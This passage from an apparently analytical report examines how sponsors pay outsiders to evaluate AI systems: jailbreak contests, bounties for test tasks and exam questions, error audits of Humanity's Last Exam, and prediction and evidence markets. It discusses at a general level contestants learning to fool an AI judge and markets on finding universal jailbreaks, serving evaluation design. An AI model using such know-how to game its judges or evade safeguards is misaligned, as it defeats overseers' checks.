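Even the winners earned modest amounts. In spring 2025, the highest earner among the top ten participants, who placed fourth, made $9,262 for up to a month's work. Forbes described a security engineer at a games company who earned $10,000 in almost a year from more than 1,000 challenges, or less than $10 each.

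The jobs a contest leads to can be worth more than its prizes. The top ten contestants in spring 2025 were also offered fast-tracked interviews at Gray Swan and the AI Security Institute, and by that June Gray Swan had hired more than ten of its contestants as contractors (Gray Swan, 2025). For a sponsor short of evaluators, finding a few good ones may alone justify the cost of a contest.

### Fooling the judge

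A participant who gets instant verdicts can learn what the judge accepts as well as what the model will do. The late 2025 contest reduced this risk by using two judges in most scenarios. A simple program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action, and a language model scored the agent's reply to the user. The program is much harder to fool because it only checks whether an action happened, such as sending a file. The language model passed any reply it scored above 7 out of 10, a threshold the organisers took from earlier contests and did not test on the new data. Two of the 41 scenarios relied on the language model alone.

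Gray Swan judged each attack only once, and many successful attacks failed when it reran them on the same models. A success in the contest showed that an attack could work, but not how reliably. Rerunning every attack would have cost too much, but an organiser could rerun those that decide the larger prizes.

Organisers also have to work out whether a person or a program wrote the attacks. Gray Swan's 2025 rules banned automation, but such bans are hard to enforce online. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) explains why in a study of contests in which people solve security puzzles. One event that allowed limited help from AI later banned about a hundred teams for letting it do everything. The temptation to automate is especially strong when speed breaks ties and every successful attack earns money.

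Banning automated attacks makes sense if the sponsor wants to recruit people or find out what human attackers can do. But real attackers will use whatever tools they have. A sponsor who mainly wants to find weaknesses could therefore run a separate contest for automated attacks, with its own prizes and a limit on computing costs.

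## Paying outsiders to write the tests

Sponsors can also pay outsiders to write tests, including single exam questions, tasks for an agent, and whole benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks for comparing models. A test has to work many times, including on models built after it was written, whereas a reported jailbreak has mostly served its purpose once the developer has reproduced it and looked for a fix. Faults in a test are also easy to miss, because a model that fails a broken test looks just like one that lacks the ability.

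A sponsor should therefore check several things before paying. Someone other than the author should try to solve the test, since a missing file or an ambiguous sentence can make it impossible. The sponsor should submit a right answer, a wrong one and a partly right one to see whether the scoring works. The author has to keep the test and its solution off the public web so that models don't learn them in training. Someone who understands the danger the test is meant to measure also has to judge whether a model's success or failure would be evidence about that danger.

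METR's *Desiderata*, a guide for people who wanted to write agent tasks, gives examples of each problem. Writing software to run Python programs is a poor test because models have probably trained on existing code for it, so an obscure new language is better. An agent can guess the answer to a yes-or-no forensic puzzle, so the task writer should hide a random ten-character string instead. A task that looks like a crime may measure only whether the model refuses, so METR suggested a harmless task that needs the same skills. METR also wanted tasks where an agent's success would be alarming or its failure reassuring.

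### What four schemes paid for

METR ran a bounty for such tasks and based the pay on how long a skilled professional would need to solve them. It offered at least $300 an hour, so a ten-hour task earned about $3,000. Paying by length gives authors a reason to pad their tasks, so METR made the time estimates itself, ignored time spent waiting for a computer, and could pay less for repeated or untested steps. Especially good tasks could earn up to 50% more.

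Most tasks also needed a trial run by a skilled person who knew nothing about the solution. METR's *Quality Assurance* let the author and the tester split the bounty however they liked. If the author spent 30 hours building a task and the tester spent ten hours solving it, their $3,000 bounty would come to $75 an hour. If METR rejected the task, they would earn nothing.

METR paid out more than $100,000, enough for about 33 ten-hour tasks at the basic rate. It stopped taking submissions on 18 November 2024, according to its *Introduction* to the scheme. In *Pausing the Bounty*, METR gave no reason but invited people to suggest ideas or build tasks under contract instead.

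The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a similar bounty from late 2024, with advice from METR. AISI asked applicants for only a design at first. Those it approved would get feedback and £2,000 for computing costs while they built the evaluation. A finished task that met the criteria would earn £100 to £200 for each hour of development, or roughly £3,000 to £15,000 in total. AISI also offered to put applicants with similar ideas in touch with each other. Interest was higher than AISI expected, and it extended the first deadline by two weeks.

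AISI's method is fairer to someone whose short task takes weeks to set up, but it can reward slow work. Payments under METR's method are harder to inflate because the tester logs how long the task actually takes.

The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, bought whole benchmarks through a prize contest called SafeBench. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #53* reports that nearly 100 entries competed for $250,000 from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and eight won. Its *Work overview* lists three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. The prize money averaged about $2,500 per entry, which would hardly pay for a benchmark that takes months to build, so the contest mainly suited researchers who were already building one.

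The first-prize winner, AgentDojo, tests how useful and secure agents remain under attack. Invariant Labs and ETH Zurich had released it and presented it at a major conference in 2024, before it won. The prize may have paid for little new work, but the judges could see whether other researchers found the benchmark useful.

The largest pool paid for single questions: the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam* offered $500,000 in prizes and co-authorship of the resulting paper. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each. The centre ran the project with Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. The centre's *Competition Terms* barred the organisers and Scale AI's employees and contractors from winning, and made the judges' decisions final.

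*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam. They made more than 70,000 attempts to write a question that models would get wrong, and about 13,000 succeeded. The organisers published 2,500 questions and kept others private to check whether developers had trained their models on the public ones. The prizes averaged only $200 per public question, because most accepted questions earned no money. The exam is only an indirect guide to risk, because it covers general academic knowledge and the organisers banned questions about weapons of mass destruction.

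### How a search for hard questions collects wrong answers

Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam were told to submit a question only if the leading models of the time got it wrong, although one model was allowed to get a multiple-choice question right. This rule removes easy questions but keeps those with a wrong official answer, because a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong.

If experts write 10,000 questions and get the official answer wrong in 5% of them, 500 questions are faulty. If models match a wrong official answer only 2% of the time, a filter that removes every question where the models match the official answer will keep 490 of those 500. The number of sound questions it keeps depends on how good the models are.

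| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 490 | 9% |
| 85% | 1,425 | 490 | 26% |
| 95% | 475 | 490 | 51% |

The experts are equally careful in all three rows. The faulty share rises only because better models eliminate more of the sound questions.

The prize money can make this worse. If the models answer a question correctly, its author can reword it and try again, and each new version may introduce an ambiguity. Authors may also look for subjects that models are likely to have learned wrongly. One contributor, who posts online as sweenesm, chose an area for one question because the literature had contained false ideas, later corrected. The organisers did not use that question, though they accepted another by the same author. The strategy is legitimate, but it leads authors towards subjects where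 they are more likely to be wrong themselves.

The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, but they could miss these mistakes because the organisers did not expect them to verify each solution in full.

### What the audits found

Before releasing the exam, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. They removed or revised questions with similar problems and then audited another 200. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public set.

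After the release, the organisers ran a bounty for error reports until 21 March 2025. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* explains that they removed every correctly reported error, along with questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web. They replaced some of these with questions from a reserve and finalised the set of 2,500 questions that April.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, used its own agent and independent experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that peer-reviewed research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, as Ríos (2025) reported in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

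The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, and found disagreement on about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to flag a question. They argued that one reviewer can easily miss something important, such as a decades-old paper that confirms the answer. They also said some questions came from contributors' own experiments, which are hard to verify in the literature, and some multiple-choice questions asked only for the most plausible option.

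The argument about single reviewers is sound, so FutureHouse's 30% is probably too high. The argument about unpublished experiments is weaker, because the exam was supposed to have answers that are easy to verify. Even by the organisers' count, experts disputed nearly one in five questions in these subjects.

A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), followed in February 2026. Experts working with the Chinese company Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions with help from AI models. They approved 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and classed 689 as uncertain. Some corrections changed only the explanation, and some uncertain questions needed expertise that the team lacked, so these figures do not show that three-quarters of the official answers were wrong.

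On the corrected exam, models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average. On questions where the wording or the official answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. The method may have contributed to this increase. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and the official answer as one sign of an error, so they were less likely to notice a mistake that the models shared.

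The corrections did not change the order of seven leading models, from Gemini 3 Pro at the top to Grok 4.1 at the bottom. An exam with many errors can therefore still rank models, but it is unreliable for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the original exam and 43% on the corrected one. If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model that reached 40%, GPT-5.2 would have qualified only on the corrected exam. In a test of dangerous knowledge, wrong official answers tend to make models look safer than they are.

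### How to pay for sound tests

The simplest remedy is to stop tying payment to whether models fail. METR paid according to how long a human needed to complete the task, so task authors gained nothing from a wrong official answer, and the person testing the task had a good chance of noticing one.

The best check on an official answer is an independent solver who has not seen it. If solvers in the example above caught 80% of the faulty questions and rejected no sound ones, the faulty share would fall from 26% to 6% when models have 85% accuracy, and from 51% to 17% when they have 95%. But paying an expert $100 an hour to spend two hours on each of 2,500 questions would cost $500,000, as much as the entire prize pool for Humanity's Last Exam. Checking only the 550 prizewinning questions would cost $110,000.

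Solvers also need a reason to try hard, because otherwise a sponsor can't tell whether they failed because the task was impossible or because they made little effort. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes paying professionals bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than other solvers. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. Of about 460 attempts, it used 286 successful ones, excluding failures, attempts at tasks it did not need, and attempts with problems such as forbidden AI help. A ban on AI help is especially important when solvers are checking answers, since a solver who relies on a model may repeat its mistakes.

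Paying in stages protects both the sponsor and the task writer. A sponsor could first approve a design and cover its costs, as AISI did. It could then pay most of the reward once a solver independently reaches the official answer, and the rest after a few months without a confirmed error. For tasks too long to test in full, METR accepted a shorter trial in which the tester explored the task, outlined an approach and could get hints or partial solutions.

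A bonus paid when a test is used later would give its authors a reason to maintain it. None of the four schemes advertised such a bonus, although SafeBench came close by rewarding a benchmark that was already in circulation. A bonus based on public use would favour popular benchmarks over private ones, and tests of dangerous abilities often have to stay private. The sponsor could instead pay each time it uses a test on a new model.

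Sponsors should pay reviewers whatever their verdict, plus a bonus for each error that a second expert confirms. Reviewers who earn money only by finding errors will be tempted to object to sound questions. Sponsors can also plant a few questions with known mistakes to see whether reviewers are reading carefully.

### What a test is worth once models can pass it

Even a sound test becomes less useful as models improve. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 8.3% at its launch in January 2025 to 48.4% by 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). Errors in the official answers make a test useless sooner. If 15% of them are wrong, a model that knows everything will score only about 85%, and differences between models near that level will mean little. The organisers plan to move researchers to HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, when models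 approach this limit.

Google has tried to get more information out of easy questions. In November, Kelly (2026) announced a 544-prompt test in *Humanity's First Exam*, along with a Kaggle hackathon on the reliability of language models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try, so the test was nearly saturated by the usual measure when it came out. But Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) also measured how often models were consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, and by that measure the same five averaged 85.8%. Answers to easy questions are also cheap to check, because anyone can, for example, count the coffee mugs in a picture.

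A sponsor that already owns a saturated test could rescore it this way before buying a new one. A saturated test of a dangerous ability also still shows that models have that ability, but the sponsor would need a harder test to reassure anyone.

Harder tests cost more. METR's bounty was for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and by 2026 agents were completing some programming projects that would take people weeks. At METR's old rate, a four-week task (160 working hours) would cost $48,000, and someone would have to spend another four weeks checking it. Few people would build one without a contract, so bounties work best for short questions, which a sponsor can keep private and replace as models learn to answer them.

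## Markets that pay for forecasts and evidence about AI systems

An evaluation market pays people for knowing something about a model that the current price does not yet reflect, including that a safeguard is strong. A tester who searches for weeks and finds no way past a safeguard can therefore profit by betting that nobody else will find one either, an opportunity no bounty offers.

### How a sponsor-funded market pays

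Traders on a large exchange bet against one another, but a question about one model's safeguards may attract so few people that a tester has nobody to bet against. The sponsor can solve this by funding an automated trader that always quotes a price. The standard formula for setting that price is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 2003.

Take again the example of a foundation's market on whether anyone will find a universal jailbreak within 60 days.

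1. The foundation sets a starting probability, say 50%, and an amount b that determines how much money is at stake.
2. A trader who disagrees with the probability moves it to a new one.
3. The next trader starts from the new probability and can move it again.
4. After 60 days, each trader gains or loses an amount that depends on how they changed the probability of what actually happened:

payoff = b × ln(new probability / old probability)

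The table shows the payoffs when b is $1,000. The last column gives the average profit of a trader who is right about the odds.

| Change in the probability of a jailbreak | If someone finds one | If nobody does | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 80% | Gains $470 | Loses $916 | $193 |
| 50% to 30% | Loses $511 | Gains $336 | $82 |
| 80% to 95% | Gains $172 | Loses $1,386 | $94 |

Traders earn the most on average by moving the price to match what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 80% can expect to earn $193 by moving the price to 80%, but only $148 by moving it to 90%.

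The sponsor also knows the most it can lose. If one trader moves the price from 50% to 80%, another moves it to 95%, and someone then finds a jailbreak, the sponsor pays the first trader $470 and the second $172. The total is the same $642 it would have paid a single trader for the whole move. With n possible outcomes, all equally likely at the start, the maximum loss is b × ln n, or $693 for two outcomes. A sponsor that starts at unequal odds risks more. If it sets the initial chance of a jailbreak at 10% and someone finds one, it could lose up to $2,303.

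In practice, traders buy shares that each pay $1 if their prediction is correct. A trader who moves the price from 50% to 80% buys 1,386 "yes" shares for $916 and gains or loses the same amount as under the formula. Because traders pay up front, the sponsor doesn't have to collect money from those who lose.

### What it takes to pay for testing

An average profit of $193 might interest someone who already has an opinion. It won't pay for two weeks of testing.

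Suppose testing costs $4,000 and would leave the tester 80% sure of the answer. For the tester to recover that cost on average, b has to be about $20,800, which raises the sponsor's maximum loss to about $14,400. The sponsor would usually lose less. If no one else trades and the tester's 80% is accurate, the sponsor pays $4,000 on average, the same as under a contract.

The tester is much worse off than under a contract. They have to buy about $19,000 of shares, with an 80% chance of gaining $9,800 and a 20% chance of losing the full amount. Their average profit only covers the cost of the testing, and it wouldn't cover even that if they bought fewer shares. Someone else might also run the same tests and trade first, leaving nothing to gain.

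A market makes the problem of unpaid work worse, because an unlucky tester loses money as well as time. Markets are better suited to collecting what people already know, such as the hunches of bounty hunters who have tried a model's safeguards for other reasons.

### Evidence Markets

A market price of 80% does not show how to break a safeguard or which questions a model gets wrong. To address this, Hossain and colleagues proposed in June 2026 to pay for test questions as well as forecasts.

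*Markets That Explain Themselves*, an essay from Gensyn, where two of the four researchers work, gives the example of a market on whether GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better at reviewing a type of clause in legal contracts. A litigator submits a clause that one model misreads and the other gets right. The market pays the litigator for the clause, even though the litigator has not bet on either model. Other people can bet without submitting anything, or do both. The market closes after a set number of questions, and the models' answers determine who wins the bets. Anyone can then use the questions as a test.

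The payment formula is close to the earlier one, except that the amount at stake, now written β, falls as good questions arrive:

payoff = β_new × ln(new probability) − β_old × ln(old probability)

Suppose β starts at $1,000, the two models are each priced at 50%, and a good question lowers β to $950. Someone who submits the question without changing the price receives $35 whichever model wins. If one model were already priced at 95%, the same question would earn only about $10 on average, because it would provide less information. The sponsor's maximum loss is still the starting β times ln n, or $693 here.

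Hossain and colleagues suggest scoring a question by dividing the number of models that get it wrong by the number that get it right. With four models, a question scores 3 if only one answers correctly, 1 if two do, and 0 if all or none do. This rewards questions that separate the models, but a question with a wrong official answer would also score 3 if one weak model happened to make the same mistake. The market could therefore collect faulty questions, much as Humanity's Last Exam did.

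### What the two main theorems prove

When submitted questions decide the bets, a trader who has bet on Claude may be tempted to submit only the questions that Claude gets right.

To limit this, the market draws the winner by lottery, with better odds for the model that answered more questions correctly. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the other gets 50. The better model has an 88% chance of winning at a temperature of 0.1, but only a 55% chance at a temperature of 1.

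The first theorem limits how much a trader can change the expected result by withholding questions:

total change in the models' chances of winning ≤ (1 / τ) × (questions the trader holds / questions needed to close the market)

A trader who holds 10 of the 100 questions could change each model's chance by at most 5 percentage points at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.1, the limit rises to 50 points, which is too high to constrain the trader much.

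The second theorem divides a trader's average payoff into a payment for the forecast and a payment for the questions:

average payoff = β_old × D + (β_old − β_new) × H

D measures how far the trader moved the forecast towards their own belief. H measures how uncertain that belief is, and for two models it ranges from zero at certainty to 0.69 at even odds. Hossain and colleagues use this to prove that traders do best by submitting everything they have and forecasting honestly when an outside event settles the market. When the questions settle the market, a trader might gain by holding some back, but the sponsor can make the possible gain as small as it likes by raising the temperature.

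A higher temperature greatly reduces what traders earn for a correct forecast. At a temperature of 1, someone who correctly foresees the 70-to-50 result should move the price only to 55%, which earns about $5 on average when β is $1,000. At 0.1, the same knowledge earns $328. The guarantee is also weak at moderate temperatures. For a trader with 10 of the 100 questions, the formula in the proof limits the gain from withholding to $708 at a temperature of 1, which is more than the sponsor's maximum loss. Lowering that limit to $10 takes a temperature of about 42, at which the draw is almost a coin toss. These limits are for the worst case, and the real gains from withholding would probably be much smaller.

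Hossain and colleagues reply that the draw is needed only to settle the bets, and that the sponsor can ignore it and look at which model answered more questions correctly. That is true, but if the draw is close to random, forecasts earn almost nothing and the scheme is in effect a bounty for test questions. The scheme works best when many people each hold a small share of the questions, because the sponsor can then use a low temperature.

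### Would an evidence market recruit evaluators?

The proofs assume that traders already have their questions and got them without effort or expense. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this and list the cost of producing evidence as an open problem. They have shown that someone with a good question gains by submitting it, but not that anyone would take the time to write one.

The payments in the example are discouragingly small. They cannot total more than $693 unless traders lose money to the market, so 100 questions would earn less than $7 each on average. To match the average of $200 per public question paid for Humanity's Last Exam, a sponsor buying 100 questions would have to accept a maximum loss of at least $20,000, which means starting β at about $28,900.

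Gensyn argues that an ordinary bounty would pay as much for a useless question as for a revealing one, but this is true only of a flat bounty. A sponsor could pay by the same score without a market and tell people in advance what each score earns. The market's advantage is that it automatically lowers the reward once the answer is fairly clear, which saves the sponsor money but makes a question writer's income harder to predict.

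The design makes every accepted question public so that later traders can learn from it. This is fine for questions about legal clauses but unsuitable for safety tests that ask about pathogens. A sponsor could restrict the market to vetted people, but that would reduce the number of traders.

The market also needs a way to reject false, irrelevant and duplicate questions. Hossain and colleagues give this job to an AI model. People who disagree with its decision can stake money on a challenge, which the same model decides. Hossain and colleagues admit that the model is a single point of failure. Gensyn advises against evidence markets when no judge can easily tell real evidence from fabricated evidence, or when a plain prediction market could settle the question soon and without dispute. Nobody has used the design yet.

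### Evidence from replication markets

The closest real test of markets for evaluating technical claims comes from social science. In a replication market, researchers trade shares that pay out if an independent team repeats a published study and gets the same result. The organisers usually survey participants' forecasts first, so they can check whether trading improves the forecasts.

Across four early projects, markets correctly predicted 76 of 104 results, or 73%, if any price above 50% counts as a prediction of success. The surveys got 66% right. Trading improved accuracy, but most of the information was already in the surveys, which are cheaper and easier to run.

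The largest project was part of SCORE, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that began in 2019. One team, Replication Markets, used surveys and markets to forecast results for 3,000 papers. Another, repliCATS, had small groups discuss each paper and then combined their estimates. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares both sets of forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. Both methods had a 76% chance of rating a paper that replicated above one that did not.

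For comparison, about half of SCORE's replication attempts succeeded, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), so guessing would have been right about half the time. But with only 37 results, the markets' accuracy is uncertain. If they predicted 27 correctly, their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%, and the difference between the two methods could easily be due to chance.

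A smaller study by Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, had less favourable results. They ran markets on classic psychology experiments. Traders expected 70% of the experiments to replicate, and 57% did. Prices were only moderately correlated with results (0.43, 95% interval 0.07 to 0.69). Chandrashekar and colleagues concluded that running a replication is much more informative than forecasting one.

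AI traders could make it cheaper to run many small markets. In SCORE, a team at Pennsylvania State University filled markets with trading programs. The Center for Open Science reported that neither these markets nor two other automated methods were consistently effective. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, 2026) found that markets in which people traded alongside programs matched or beat the program-only markets in most cases. SCORE's programs are a poor guide to what current models could do, so a sponsor would need to test newer models.

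In all these projects, the money for the replications came from outside the markets. The markets collected opinions from people who had read the papers, and traders didn't have to run any experiments. For AI evaluation, this supports using a market to decide which models or safety claims to test first, but it is not evidence that a market would get the testing done.

### Markets on AI leaderboards

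Markets on AI models already attract large sums, but they forecast popularity. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two best-known exchanges, let people bet on which model will lead the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare models' answers and vote for the better one. Figures in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) put Polymarket's volume in these markets at about $202 million from August 2025 to October 2026, with a monthly peak of $36 million in December 2025. Kalshi's volume over the same period was about $12 million, although the two exchanges measure volume differently.

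Polymarket and Kalshi can give different answers to similar-sounding questions. Polymarket asks which company will top the leaderboard, while Kalshi asks about particular models. In October 2026, Google won on Polymarket, but none of the three models listed on Kalshi came first. For December, Kalshi planned to check the leaderboard at 10 a.m. New York time and Polymarket at noon, and Polymarket would break any remaining tie by the alphabetical order of the companies' names. A sponsor that writes its own market needs to specify versions, settings and times in as much detail as it would in the rules of a bounty.

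Kalshi has also written terms for a market on LiveBench, another ranking of AI models. In all these markets, traders only predict the published results of tests that others run. The markets can show which company people expect to lead, but not whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

Money also concentrates on a few popular questions. Struct, a site that tracks prediction markets, recorded $85 from seven traders in a market on whether the Chinese developer Z.ai would reach first place by the end of 2026. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) estimates that about 90% of Kalshi's trading volume is sports betting. Listing a safety question on a large exchange does not guarantee that it will attract traders.

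Accuracy can suffer when few people trade. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi's forecasts beat every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races it studied. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days and had little trading, were less accurate. A market on a single AI safeguard would probably resemble those district markets more than a market on a presidential election.

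### Delphi and Prediction Arena

Gensyn has come closest to running a market as part of an evaluation. In December 2025, it opened its Delphi platform with a market on a reasoning benchmark (Gensyn, 2025). Traders bought stakes in freely available models while the models worked through rounds of the test, and prices moved as results came in. The traders did not supply the test questions. According to Gensyn's *Introducing Delphi*, the platform used the logarithmic scoring rule and test tokens with no cash value.

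Gensyn (2026) relaunched Delphi in April 2026 as a general platform where anyone can create a market and AI models decide the outcome. By then, Gensyn had abandoned the logarithmic rule because whoever supplies the initial money often loses it, according to its *Building Delphi*. Winners are now paid from a pool of traders' stakes and a deposit from the market's creator.

This makes sense for a company that wants thousands of markets and can't subsidise them all. It is less useful for a safety sponsor, who expects to pay for information. When payments come from a pool, an expert profits mainly from other people's mistakes, and on an obscure question about a safeguard there may be nobody to bet against.

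*Prediction Arena* (2026) instead uses markets to test AI models. It gave one group of models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, on the reasoning that a model can profit only by forecasting better than the crowd. A second group of newer models traded with simulated money. This method measures how well models forecast and trade, and it needs no outside evaluators.

### Questions that are too expensive to settle

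A market on whether an AI system has a dangerous ability still needs a test at the end to decide who was right. If each test costs $10,000, settling 100 markets would cost $1 million.

The sponsor could instead let people trade on all 100 questions, then choose five at random, test only those, and refund the trades on the rest. Traders would have to take every question seriously because any might be chosen. Replication Markets worked in a similar way. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) described forecasts for thousands of claims, of which researchers would replicate only about 5%.

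Testing five questions would save $950,000, but with a 5% chance of settlement, a trader's average profit would fall from $193 to about $10. The sponsor could restore that profit by raising b from $1,000 to $20,000. Its maximum loss would stay at about $69,300, since it would pay 20 times as much on one-twentieth of the questions. But a trader who was wrong on a tested question would lose about $18,300 instead of $916. Random settlement therefore suits large groups of small forecasts, where each trader can spread the risk over many questions.

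The sponsor must draw the sample at random after trading ends. If traders could guess which models the sponsor would test, they would ignore the others.

### Questions that nobody can settle

Some questions have no safe or practical test, such as whether a model would help a terrorist group finish a biological weapon.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a way to pay forecasters without ever learning the answer. Forecasters report in turn, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of ending. When it ends, most forecasters earn more the closer their forecast was to the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and may have other information, so their forecast can stand in for the truth. Nobody knows in advance who will be last, so everyone has a reason to predict what a better-informed person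 would conclude.

Forecasters in this design profit from reporting honestly as long as they expect the others to be honest. If they expect everyone to repeat the starting probability, they profit from repeating it too. A biologist who alone understands a danger would also need later forecasters to recognise that the warning is right, because otherwise the market would penalise the biologist for disagreeing with them.

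*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is sceptical about settling ordinary markets on their own final prices, arguing that without an outside result such a market is a bubble with no underlying value. The survey describes a replication market whose organisers settled it this way because the replications were taking too long. The market had predicted 75% of the results correctly, but the traders had expected real replications to decide their pay, so its success is no evidence that people would forecast well if they knew that only the final price would decide it.

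Self-resolving markets are related to peer prediction, a group of methods that pay people according to how their answers compare with others' answers to the same question. For example, a sponsor might ask several biologists to judge independently how dangerous a model's answer is, and pay each one partly for agreeing with the rest. More careful versions correct for agreement that would happen by chance.

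Peer prediction works badly when the judges also trade. Hossain and colleagues decided against using it to check evidence because a judge who has already bet would approve only the questions that help that bet. A judge who plans to bet later would want to reject every question, since each accepted question reduces the money left to win. A sponsor could avoid both problems by barring judges from trading.

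Combining these methods is safer than relying on agreement alone. For dangerous abilities, a sponsor could ask related questions that it can test, such as whether a model will solve a set of harmless laboratory problems, and settle a random sample of those questions. It would then have to argue separately that performance on the harmless problems is a good guide to the danger.

### Insider trading

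The people who work on a model know the most about it, so their forecasts are valuable, but it is unfair for them to trade on what they know. OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that an analytics firm had flagged 77 suspicious positions on OpenAI-related events, held by 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser.

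Exchanges respond by banning some people from trading. The rules in Solflare's *Which AI will be the first to hit 1500 on Chatbot Arena?* exclude employees of the organisation that publishes the ranking and anyone with important non-public information. The second exclusion would defeat the purpose of an evaluation market, because a tester who has just spent two weeks attacking a model has that kind of information.

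A sponsor could instead let testers trade on what they found themselves but exclude the developer's staff, the people who run the deciding test, and anyone who has seen its results. Testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement for a bounty would need permission to trade, because even a change in price can reveal that someone has found a flaw. The sponsor should also keep bets small compared with the bounty for the same flaw. Otherwise, a tester who has bet that nobody will find a jailbreak could earn more by hiding one than by reporting it.

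### Manipulation

A developer might want to use a market to make its model look safe. In the earlier example, suppose the price correctly gives an 80% chance that someone will find a jailbreak, and the developer pushes it down to 50%. With b at $1,000, this costs the developer $193 on average. A trader who knows the true probability can earn the same average amount by pushing the price back, so the manipulation fails if there are plenty of informed traders. In a thin market, the false price might last until the market closes, and a company about to release a product can easily afford $193.

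*How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) presents a model of what happens to prices after someone tries to manipulate them, along with the first large field experiment on the question. The model predicts that manipulation can affect prices in the long run as well as the short run, partly because other traders may treat the false price as information. A sponsor should therefore be cautious about using a market price to decide whether to release an AI model, and should at least check how many people traded and whether one account moved the price.

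Someone can also manipulate the result that settles the market. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* showed in an offline simulation of Arena that about a thousand votes could change the rankings if the site had no defences. The researchers worked with Arena's developers to add protections. But with as much as $36 million traded in a month, people have a strong incentive to manipulate even a well-defended leaderboard. Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* terms also exclude revisions made after the market expires, so traders would keep their winnings even if Arena later corrected a manipulated ranking.

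A private test run by the sponsor is harder to influence than a public vote, but traders have to trust the sponsor. The sponsor should therefore fix the questions and the pass mark before trading opens, and have someone independent confirm afterwards that neither changed.

### Legal limits

US law on prediction markets is unsettled. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator, treats bets on events as financial contracts under its control. Several states regard the exchanges that offer them as illegal gambling businesses. Courts have disagreed, and the Supreme Court may take up the question.

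On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a rule for deciding which event contracts are against the public interest. The rule limits contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and takes effect in 60 days, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). These categories seem unlikely to cover a market on whether a model will pass a coding test, but they might cover one on whether a model could help someone carry out a biological attack. A sponsor of the latter would be wise to word the question in terms of a defined test.

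Exchanges also face new reporting requirements. The National Law Review's *CFTC Finalizes Event-Contract Data Reporting Rule* describes a rule of 23 November 2026 that replaces the informal arrangements exchanges had used to report some event contracts since 2017. Some requirements will apply 60 days after official publication, and others not until the second half of 2027. A foundation that wants a few forecasts about one model has little reason to open its own exchange and take on these obligations.

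The sponsor could instead pay a panel of testers a fixed fee plus a bonus calculated with a scoring rule. Testers would not stake their own money, so the legal risk would probably be lower, though the sponsor would still need advice on local law. The replication surveys suggest that such a panel would forecast nearly as well as a market.

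## Finding the first participants

A new scheme has to attract testers and funders at the same time. Testers hesitate to spend weeks on a bounty that has never paid anyone, and foundations hesitate to fund one that no tester has joined. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* describes software bounties as two-sided markets, and such markets usually face this cold-start problem when they open.

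Testers have good reason to wait for a record of fair payment. When Akgul and colleagues asked 56 bug hunters what bothered them, 30 mentioned slow or missing replies and 26 mentioned rewards lower than they had expected. Ten of the 24 hunters interviewed used published reports to judge a programme, but a new programme has none, so testers can't check its sponsor for either problem. A confidential programme may never have any.

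Hunters care much less about a programme's age than about its reputation. Based on the survey ratings, a typical hunter would rank reputation above age about 79% of the time. Hunters also rated a safe harbour slightly above reputation, and a sponsor can offer one from the first day.

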